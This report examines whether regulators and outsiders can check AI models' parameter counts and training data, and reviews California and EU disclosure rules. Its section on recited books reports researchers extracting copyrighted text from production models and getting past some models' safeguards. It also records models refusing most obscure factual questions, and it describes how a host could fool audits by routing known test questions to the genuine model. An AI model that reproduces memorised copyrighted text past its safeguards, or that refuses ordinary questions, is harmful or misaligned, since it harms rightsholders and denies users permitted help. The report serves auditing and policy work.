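The two methods give very different figures for closed models. Nikolić's lower bound for GPT-4.1 is 111 billion parameters, a twentieth of Li's central estimate. Both could be right, but only if the bound is looser than any that Nikolić found for an open model. For Claude Sonnet 4, Nikolić's bound is the higher figure, at 405 billion. The model's score on Li's questions corresponds to about 49 billion, with an interval that ends below 160 billion. Li's figure is probably much too low, because the model refused 85% of the questions in Li's fifth tier.

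A developer could lower either kind of estimate on purpose. It could train its model to decline obscure questions, which users might welcome, or to stop reciting famous books, which the developer could present as a copyright measure. Nikolić assumes that developers don't do this and makes no claim about those who do. The method also requires the tester to switch off extended reasoning, which some models don't allow, including OpenAI's o-series.

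### A threshold of one trillion parameters

Suppose a law applied to models with at least one trillion total parameters, and the regulator had only Li's estimates. Of the 33 models with 90% intervals in Li's main table, only three have intervals entirely above the threshold: GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8's interval is entirely below it, ending at 753 billion. MiniMax M3's ends almost exactly at one trillion, and the other 28 intervals span the threshold. Lower thresholds would be much easier to apply.

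| Threshold | Interval entirely above | Interval includes or touches the threshold | Interval entirely below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 billion | 31 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 trillion | 3 | 29 | 1 |

Even the four clear results at one trillion are doubtful. Claude Opus 4.8 may be below the threshold only because it refuses so many questions. The other three depend on extending Li's line past nearly all the models used to fit it. The only ones with about a trillion parameters or more were DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion, and Moonshot's Kimi models, at about one trillion.

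A regulator that ignored the intervals and used the central estimates would badly misjudge the size of some models, including two open DeepSeek models whose true sizes are known. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but Li's method estimates 1.5 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but the method estimates 181 billion when reasoning is switched off. Both models would fall on the wrong side of the threshold, and the regulator would think the smaller one was about eight times the size of the larger one.

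Nikolić's method couldn't place any model above one trillion parameters either. He calculated lower bounds for 21 closed models, and the highest is 433 billion, for Claude Opus 4.6. His comparison with known models can't give more than 405 billion, because he had no larger dense model to compare with. A lower bound also can't show that a model is below a threshold.

The parameter counts lawmakers have written down are far below a trillion. All 21 of Nikolić's bounds are above the one billion in recital 98 of the AI Act, though the lowest, two billion for GPT-5.4 nano, is outside the range of sizes he calibrated on. All 33 of Li's intervals start above 70 billion, so those models would meet Executive Order 14110's "at least tens of billions" on any reading of that phrase. Outside estimates of the leading models are good enough for tests like these, but they would be least useful for a law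 that tried to single out the very largest models.

### What a regulator could do with an estimate

An outside estimate could expose a gross understatement. If a developer declared 50 billion parameters for a model that Nikolić bounds at 405 billion, the regulator would have good reason to ask for the files and count the parameters. A smaller one would probably go unnoticed. The developer in the earlier example declares 35 billion parameters for a model with 70 billion, and that factor of two is well within Li's interval and within the error that Ellis and colleagues report.

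The regulator also couldn't treat a large discrepancy as proof of a false declaration. If DeepSeek V4 Flash were a closed model and DeepSeek truthfully declared 284 billion parameters, the declaration would look false because Li's interval would start at about 470 billion. A developer could clear itself by letting the regulator count the parameters, so a wrong suspicion would lead to an inspection. A fine based on the estimate alone would be much harder to justify.

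A low estimate is weaker evidence than a high one, because refusals, heavy fine-tuning and deliberate concealment all make a model look smaller than it is. A developer trying to stay under a threshold would want its model to be underestimated. A regulator should therefore not clear a model on the basis of a low estimate.

Li suggests combining estimates based on a model's knowledge and its price, which might narrow the interval. If both estimated the same quantity with independent errors of up to a factor of 3.2, averaging them on a logarithmic scale would reduce the factor to about 2.3. But price mostly reflects active parameters, while knowledge reflects total parameters, so for a mixture-of-experts model the checker would first have to assume a ratio between the two.

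### Whether the counted model is the one being served

An exact parameter count is of little use if the developer or a hosting company serves users a different model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet". Most models give similar answers to most of these questions, but each also often gives some unusual ones. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then attributed new sets of answers to the model most likely to have produced them. With 40 answers, this method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance.

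In October 2026, Parikh tested 13 open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosting companies. The audit covered 96 endpoints (separate addresses through which companies serve models) and cost $7.20. The answers matched the advertised model at 92 endpoints. Of the other four, one was probably serving the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remained unresolved.

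The company serving the fourth endpoint advertised it as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Google's Gemma 4 31B. When Parikh asked the model's name three times, two of the replies gave Gemma 4. The company also charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens on three test messages, exactly the counts Gemma 4's tokenizer produces, while Maverick's produces 15, 40 and 21. The company told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release but didn't explain the token counts. Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters and Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion, so a register that relied on the advertised name would have overstated the model's size about thirteenfold.

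Identifying the model that a closed model is based on can occasionally indicate its parameter count as well. The company Writer sells a closed model called Palmyra X5 and hasn't said what it is based on. Its answers are closest to those of Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba. If Writer fine-tuned that model in the ordinary way, Palmyra X5 would also have about 235 billion parameters. Parikh cautions that similar answers don't prove that one model comes from the other.

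The method can only choose among models whose answers it already has, so it would assign an unknown model to the most similar known one. It may also miss smaller changes. In a separate test, 18 of the 92 matching endpoints gave answers that differed measurably from those of other companies serving the same model, but were still closest to the claimed model. A company that knew the questions could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Parikh suggests keeping a changing set of secret questions to prevent this, but hasn't tested the idea.

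Open models are the easiest to audit this way because several companies serve each one, so a checker can compare their answers. For a closed model, a regulator would have to collect the reference answers itself from a copy whose parameters it had counted.

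## Inferring training data from a finished model

An outsider who has a finished model but none of its training records must look for traces of the data in the model. Researchers do this by measuring how well the model predicts a text, planting markers in text before developers collect it, prompting the model to reproduce passages, and studying its tokenizer. These methods can sometimes show that a developer used a particular source, but they can rarely rule one out, and they don't measure the size of the data set.

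### The loss test and its errors

Membership inference means working out whether a given text or other record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, posed the problem for classifiers, including one trained on hospital discharge records. For language models, the simplest test relies on the fact that training lowers a model's loss on the texts it uses. The tester calculates the model's average loss on a text x and concludes that x was in the training data if

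loss(x) < τ

where τ is a cut-off that the tester chooses. The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. Raising the cut-off raises both. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

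*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that the loss test wrongly flags many texts as training data because some texts are easy for any model to predict. A standard software licence, for example, has a low loss whether or not the developer copied it from the complainant's website.

For legal evidence, the false positive rate matters most, because false positives can lead to accusations against innocent developers. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 articles with a test that has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. If the developer used none of the articles, the test still flags about 500. A test with rates of 1% and 0.001% would miss nearly every article a developer did use, but its positive results would be much stronger evidence. It is 1,000 times as likely to flag a used article as an unused one, compared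 with 12 times for the first test.

Even a low average false-positive rate may not satisfy a court. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests often flag records that were not used in training but closely resemble one that was. They describe how an accused company could discredit an auditor before a judge or jury by running the auditor's own test on such lookalikes.

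### Results on language models

In 2024, membership inference looked almost useless on language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). On models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, no test reached an AUC above 0.6 except on computer code, where 0.5 is what guessing would score. On Wikipedia articles, the loss test scored 0.516 for the largest model. Duan and colleagues gave two main reasons. Developers usually train a model on each text only about once, among a huge number of others, so each text leaves little trace. The texts used in training also overlapped with those that weren't. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the unused Wikipedia articles appeared in the training data.

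Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated whether stronger tests would give better results. Their method corrects for how hard each text is to predict. They trained many reference models, each on a random half of the same large pool of web texts. For any text, they could then compare the target model's loss with the losses of reference models that had trained on the text and those that hadn't. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each test.

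The tests beat guessing, but not by much. When Hayes and colleagues trained the target models in the usual way, with 20 tokens per parameter and one pass through the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It was highest for a model with 85 million parameters and only 0.553 for the largest. Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be training data for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were. Guessing would have found about 500, because half the pool was training data.

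The tests worked better on repeated data. The AUC was 0.744 for a model trained twice on half of a data set, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it. Data that a developer repeats many times, like the text the European Commission's model G was trained on 164 times, should therefore be easier to detect than ordinary web pages.

An outsider could hardly run this test on a leading model. Training 128 reference models the size of the earlier 70-billion-parameter example would take about 8 × 10^26 operations, and the outsider would also need similar training data. Other tests need less computation and data, but *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) still assumes that the auditor can see the probability the model gives each token. To audit fine-tuning data, the auditor must also be able to query the model as it was before fine-tuning.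 Interfaces to closed models often return only text. A regulator could obtain the necessary access through a power like the one in Article 92 of the AI Act, but a publisher could not.

A developer can also make membership tests less reliable by paraphrasing its training data. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on original texts and, separately, on paraphrases that kept the meaning. Nine membership tests found some evidence of training on the originals, but they did much worse when the model had been trained on the paraphrases. Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference isn't sufficient evidence on its own. They note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US copyright case about books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical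 analysis of the model.

### The missing comparison

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a more basic objection that would apply even to a much better test. To know the false positive rate, a tester has to know how the model would have behaved if the developer had left the text out. Finding out directly would mean retraining the model without the text, which is too expensive and requires data that only the developer has.

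One substitute testers have tried is to compare the disputed articles with articles published after the developer stopped collecting data. But later articles mention new people and events, so a model may predict them less well for that reason alone. Duan and colleagues found that this difference explained some earlier reports of success. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces the problem, but it doesn't show whether the model was trained on older articles, and the developer may have stopped collecting from that source much earlier.

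Another substitute is a text that the author could have published but didn't, such as an earlier draft. Zhang and colleagues use *Harry Potter* to explain why this can fail. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random from a list, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely. A developer then removes every *Harry Potter* book from its data but keeps Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites. Its model will still predict the books better with the real name than with "Leo Osborne", so anyone relying on the test would wrongly conclude that the developer had used the books. The test fails because publishing the books also changed the rest of the web, and we can't tell from a draft what the web would have contained if the draft had been published instead.

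### Planted markers

Zhang and colleagues accept a test in which the publisher chooses the text at random and nobody else has a reason to repeat it. For example, a news site could add a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of an article. Later, the site calculates the model's loss on the planted number and on all the numbers it could have chosen, and ranks them. If the developer didn't train on the article, the model has no reason to favour the planted number. The probability that it lands among the k best-ranked numbers by chance is

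false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of possible choices. With a billion possible numbers, a place in the top 1,000 has a false positive rate of at most one in a million. The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

Markers work only if publishers add them before developers collect the text, and developers may remove them unintentionally when cleaning web pages. A marker may also appear too rarely in the training data for a model to learn it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.892 for several kinds of marker, and more than 0.86 after complete paraphrasing. But these figures come from 36,000 simulated trials, not from models trained on marked text.

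A publisher can also watermark its text by using a secret key to favour certain words. Zhang and colleagues say that testers can detect whether a model was trained on watermarked text even if it makes up only 5% of the training text. But for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 5% is 750 billion tokens, far more than a typical publisher owns. The method therefore seems better suited to fine-tuning data, where a single source can make up a large share.

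### Testing a whole collection

A weak test can become informative when applied to many documents at once. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference does work on language models, but only at this scale. Suppose a test flags 52% of documents used in training and 50% of unused ones. It is nearly worthless on one document, but on 10,000 independent documents it would flag about 5,200 if the developer had used them and 5,000 if not. Chance typically moves the total by only about 50, so the difference is clear.

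*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes that a trusted arbiter run such a test for an author, with more access to the model than the public has. But the arbiter still needs a fair comparison. If an editor polished the author's published chapters, they may be slightly easier to predict than the unpublished drafts, and the test might flag 52% of the published chapters as training data even if the developer never used them. Testing more chapters would make this false result look more certain.

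*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method for testing whether a model was trained on a particular dataset, using only the model's answers. The method can fail if the developer used less than half of the dataset, so a developer that took a modest sample of a large database might go undetected.

### Recited books

The most persuasive evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces when it was not in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues accept this as proof of training because the chance of a model producing such a passage without training on it is negligible. The usual minimum length is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

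Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, repeating this from a new starting point every ten characters. The table shows the share of each of two books that lay within passages the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing on each attempt. All three models in the table had trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books that includes both.

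| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

As a check, Cooper and colleagues ran the method on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting data for Llama 3.1. It extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tried Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The model reproduced a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but these were quotations from the Bible, a Barack Obama speech and other famous sources. Extraction can therefore show that a model learned a passage without identifying the file it came from.

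Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, got similar results from closed models. They supplied a short opening from a book, asked the model to continue, and counted only passages of at least 100 words that nearly matched the original. For the first *Harry Potter* book, their best runs gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
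|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, and the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Most of the other copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. A novel from July 2025, too recent for any of the four models to have trained on, yielded nothing.

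Short matches are much weaker evidence than long ones. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar but newer ones. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false positive rate was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

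They propose using such comparisons to set the standard of proof. To keep the false positive rate at or below 0.1%, a tester with 5,000 comparison passages would accept as proof only scores above the fifth-highest among them. This partly answers Zhang and colleagues, but the limit on false positives holds only if the comparison passages resemble the disputed ones. For a single book, the researchers took comparison passages from a later book by the same author, which they call a best effort.

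*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises a study that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from fine-tuned models. The study counted matches as short as five words, pooled 100 outputs for every excerpt, and prompted the models with detailed plot summaries that could leak the text. It also made no comparison with books that were not used in training. Cooper published the criticism after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the study in court.

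### What tokenizers reveal

A tokenizer can reveal the mixture of languages and sources in the text used to build it. Most developers build theirs with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were most common. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the sample contained a lot of computer code.

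Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this into a calculation. They took samples of each language or type of text and counted the pairs in them. At every step, the proportions α have to satisfy

Σ αᵢ × (count of the merged pair in category i) ≥ Σ αᵢ × (count of any other pair in category i)

A program then looks for the proportions that best satisfy all these conditions. On tokenizers the researchers built themselves, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixes of five languages and about 1.3 points for mixes of five types of English text, such as books and web pages. For commercial tokenizers, the researchers estimated that code made up 63% of the text for GPT-3.5, and that languages other than English made up 39% for GPT-4o and 47% for Mistral NeMo.

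These figures describe the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those merges are evidence about OpenAI's data. The method also gives only proportions. If a developer had used a thousand times as much text with the same mixture, the merges would be in the same order because every count would rise by the same factor.

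Tokenizers may also hold evidence about particular data sets. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, look for strings that are rare in general but common in one data set, since these become tokens only if they appear often enough in the training text. The method is practical because developers often publish their tokenizers. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists downloadable tokenizers from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and DeepSeek, and describes them as trained on the models' own pre-training data.

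### Why a negative result proves little

A model can train on a book and keep little or no detectable trace of it. Pythia 12B trained on *Harry Potter*, but the extraction test found memorised text covering only 0.40% of the book. In the 2026 study with matched books, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but found practically no evidence that it had memorised *Killer Instinct*, although Meta had trained it on both. They state that failing to extract a text is not evidence that the developer left it out.

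Memorised text can also be nearly impossible to get out of a model. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was recoverable word for word within 100,000 attempts. The researchers could detect the rest because they could read Llama's exact probabilities, which users of a closed model often can't. Refusals also hide memorised text, as with GPT-4.1. Saved copies of the model from different stages of training would allow a stronger memorisation test, but the developer holds them.

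A developer accused of training on a source therefore can't clear itself by showing that its model doesn't reproduce that source. Nor can a regulator use such a result to certify that a developer didn't use prohibited data.

### A rule on biological sequences

For a rule like the biological threshold in Executive Order 14110, an outsider could probably establish that a model had trained on some protein sequences. Proteins are chains built from 20 standard amino acids, so a model that assigns each one equal probability has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0, per amino acid. A model with a much lower loss on many different proteins has almost certainly learned from protein data.

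Identifying the database would be harder. Related species have similar versions of the same protein, so a sequence the developer never used may closely resemble one it did. Rezaei and Liu's lookalike problem could therefore be worse for proteins than for news articles. A database owner could plant random sequences as markers, but scientists who use the database would need a way to tell them from real ones, and developers could use it to remove them.

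None of this would settle whether the data was "primarily" biological, as the order required. In the earlier example, that depended partly on how often the developer had repeated the protein sequences. Repetition strengthens the signal, but Hayes and colleagues found that longer texts and texts that come later in training can do the same, so a checker couldn't work out the number of passes from the signal's strength. A checker might be able to infer from a tokenizer the share of protein data in the text used to build it, but not how often the developer repeated that data in training. A protein model may also use a fixed vocabulary of one token per amino acid, which gives no information about the mixture.

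These methods would work better for a rule that covered any model trained on a listed source, because one sound positive result would be enough to bring the model under the rule. A developer that wanted to show that its model was not covered would have to let others inspect its records.

### A rule on total tokens

These methods would be almost no help in enforcing a rule that covered models trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. A tester who recovered 100 complete books of 100,000 words each would prove the use of about 13 million tokens, less than a millionth of a 15-trillion-token training run.

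In principle, a tester could sample documents from a large public collection, estimate what share the developer had used, and multiply by the size of the collection. The share would be

(share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a test has a true positive rate of 6% and a false positive rate of 5%, and it flags 5.5% of the sample, the estimated share of the sample that was in the training data is 50%. If the false positive rate is really 5.4%, the estimate drops to 17%. The tester would therefore need to know the test's error rates very precisely, and Zhang and colleagues object that nobody can measure them for a closed model.

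Even a correct share would leave out private and synthetic text, and it would count each document once however often the developer repeated it. The developer in the earlier example, which declares 30 trillion tokens but trained on 15 trillion, could claim that it went through the same text twice, and a third party could not reliably disprove this from the finished model.

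## What disclosure and inspection rules for training data have produced so far

California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but not parameter counts. Most of the summaries are too general for outsiders to test. In China and in some US copyright suits, people examine the data itself, which can establish much more if the developer shows them everything it used.

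### What California requires

California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, covers generative AI systems that are publicly available in the state, including free ones. *Civil Code section 3111*, as published by Public.Law, gave developers until 1 January 2026 to post documentation about their training data on their own websites. They must do this for systems released since the start of 2022, and again before each new release or substantial modification.

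Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the twelve topics that a developer must address:

- the sources or owners of the data sets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points
- the types of data points
- whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
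- whether the data includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information (facts about groups of consumers)
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
- when the developer first used the data
- whether the developer used synthetic data

California's AB 2013 lets developers give the number of data points as a general range, or as an estimate if the data set keeps changing. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the law asks for a "high-level summary" but doesn't specify how detailed it must be. The law also has no penalties of its own, so the Attorney General would probably have to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law. By January 2026 he had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement.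 The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

Developers don't have to give the data sets to anyone, so readers and regulators can check a summary only against what has become public in other ways.

### What developers filed in California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. Anthropic's filing is longer. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, checked it against the law item by item. The two companies gave these answers on six of the topics:

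| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers, synthetic data | Public internet, third-party providers, labelling services, users who opted in, internal generation |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Protected material | May be included | May be included |
| Aggregate consumer information | May be included | May be included, if present in the sources |
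| Collection period | About 2018 to the present | Refers readers to each model's documentation |
| First use | 2021 | No date |

Neither company names a data set. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their filings on these two. The law also covers companies that substantially modify someone else's model, so there could be many such filings. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is similarly general, listing its sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

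Johnston thinks Anthropic's "billions" is too low by a factor of at least 10,000, because Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Fifteen trillion is 15,000 billion, so "billions" isn't strictly false, but it gives almost no information. OpenAI's "trillions" is closer to the likely figure but doesn't show whether the company used more than 10 trillion tokens, and neither word would help a regulator apply a threshold.

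Johnston also found omissions by checking filings against other evidence. In its filing, Anthropic refers readers to its system cards (the technical reports it publishes with its models) for collection dates, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't give them. The filing also doesn't mention the company's buying and scanning of printed books, or the pirated collections that came to light in litigation. Anthropic could reply that a high-level summary needn't include such detail. Johnston still considers the filing perhaps the best from a leading developer.

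OpenAI says it first used its data sets in 2021, but it published GPT-3 in 2020, trained on a large collection of web pages and books. The company may be referring only to systems that the law covers, though the filing doesn't say so.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, three days before the deadline. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. xAI argued that publishing information about its data sets would destroy their value as secrets. It also argued that the law was too vague and that it violated the First Amendment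 by compelling the company to speak.

Sokhansanj explains that xAI's trade-secret claim depends on how much detail the law requires. If general statements like OpenAI's are enough, xAI has to show why a similar statement would harm it more than it harmed its competitors. The law also covers systems released before it was passed, which helps xAI's case because developers at that time may reasonably have expected to keep such information confidential.

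District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in early March 2026. He accepted that training data sets could be trade secrets, but Jones Walker's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) reports that he found xAI's account too abstract because the company hadn't shown how its data sets differed from its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". On the speech claim, he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely than other speech. He ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, so the constitutional questions remain open.

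xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the parties disagree about how strictly judges should review the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes three possible standards. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a law closely tailored to it. Bernal applied an intermediate test. California wants the lenient test that courts use for factual, uncontroversial information about products.

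xAI argued in its opening brief that "consumer curiosity" was not a sufficient reason to compel disclosure (MLex, *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*, 2026). California replied that the information helps consumers choose between products (brief quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit thatfiled a brief supporting the state with a coalition of scholars and civil society groups, compared the training data summary to an ingredient label and noted that xAI had already posted such a summary. Columbia University's Knight Institute also argued for lenient review (case page, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

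The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, but Transformer warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten the disclosure duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

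According to Popular AI, California's lawyers defend the law partly by arguing that broad descriptions are enough to comply, and that xAI has yet to identify any particular secret it would lose. But no one can verify descriptions that general. If California required a complete list of sources, outsiders could check much more, but xAI's trade-secret claim would be stronger. In its reply brief, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect.

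### The EU's public summary

The EU requires more detail. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". It has a section for each kind of source: public data sets, licensed and other private data, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else. Developers also tick one of three size ranges for each type of content.

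| Type of content | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The upper limit of the middle range for text is 10,000 times the lower limit, and the highest range has no upper limit. The developer in the earlier example, which declares 30 trillion tokens but trained on 15 trillion, would tick the same box for either figure.

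OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how one leading developer completed the form. OpenAI ticked the highest range for text, images, audio and video. The only data set it named was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, it ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no", and described "broad partnerships".

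Under the template, developers are supposed to list the top 10% of crawled domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from them. OpenAI instead listed categories, such as patent repositories and government resources, and named no domains. A publisher therefore can't tell from the summary whether its site was an important source.

Some of OpenAI's answers are more useful. The company named its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can look for its visits in their server logs, though a visit doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the page. It also named three models that generated synthetic data: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A regulator checking training compute would need this information because the Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate such data.

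OpenAI's EU and California filings also appear to give different dates. In its California filing, the company says it began collecting data in about 2018. In its EU summary, it says the crawled data dates from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. The earlier date may refer to pages somebody else archived, but an outside reader can't tell from the filings. A regulator could ask OpenAI to explain.

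### How many EU summaries are missing

Developers were slow to publish summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 that November, both with only brief descriptions of the training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found five summaries by 12 January 2026. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duty to publish them until 2 August. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as version 1 and dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began.

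The research group AIAL has kept count since then, publishing its first figures in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and later ones in *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Date of count | Summaries found | Models apparently without one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Later in 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The number of summaries doubled, but the share of models without one stayed at a little over a third. The counts are preliminary, and the later one covers more models, so they don't show whether any particular group of developers improved its compliance. The August count leaves out models whose developers have until 2027.

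AIAL scores each summary for transparency and usefulness, and reports that many are vague, incomplete or hard to find. Developers must put the summary on their own website and wherever they distribute the model, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, but there is no central register. AIAL says that the AI Office is investigating compliance and that developers could be fined. Investigators can easily check whether a summary exists and is fully filled in, but they would need the developer's records to check whether it is true.

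### Voluntary disclosure

Developers have also become less open about information that no law requires them to publish. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score major developers out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the edition published in December 2025. The researchers had changed some of the criteria and added companies, so part of the fall may not reflect greater secrecy. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

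Developers also disclose parameter counts less often than they used to. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 in 2020, but outsiders have to estimate the size of its current leading models. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose the number, and the EU's public template has no field for it, although developers must include it in their confidential documentation for the AI Office.

### Lists of works

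Creators often want to know whether a developer used their work. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings. A California summary may tell her which sources to check and when xAI collected the data, but the law doesn't require a searchable list of works.

A California bill, AB 412, would go further by requiring developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. The version introduced in February 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 412*, 2025) would have let copyright owners who didn't receive a list or notice sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater. Lawmakers postponed the bill that July (Mullin, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, 2025) and were considering it again in June 2026.

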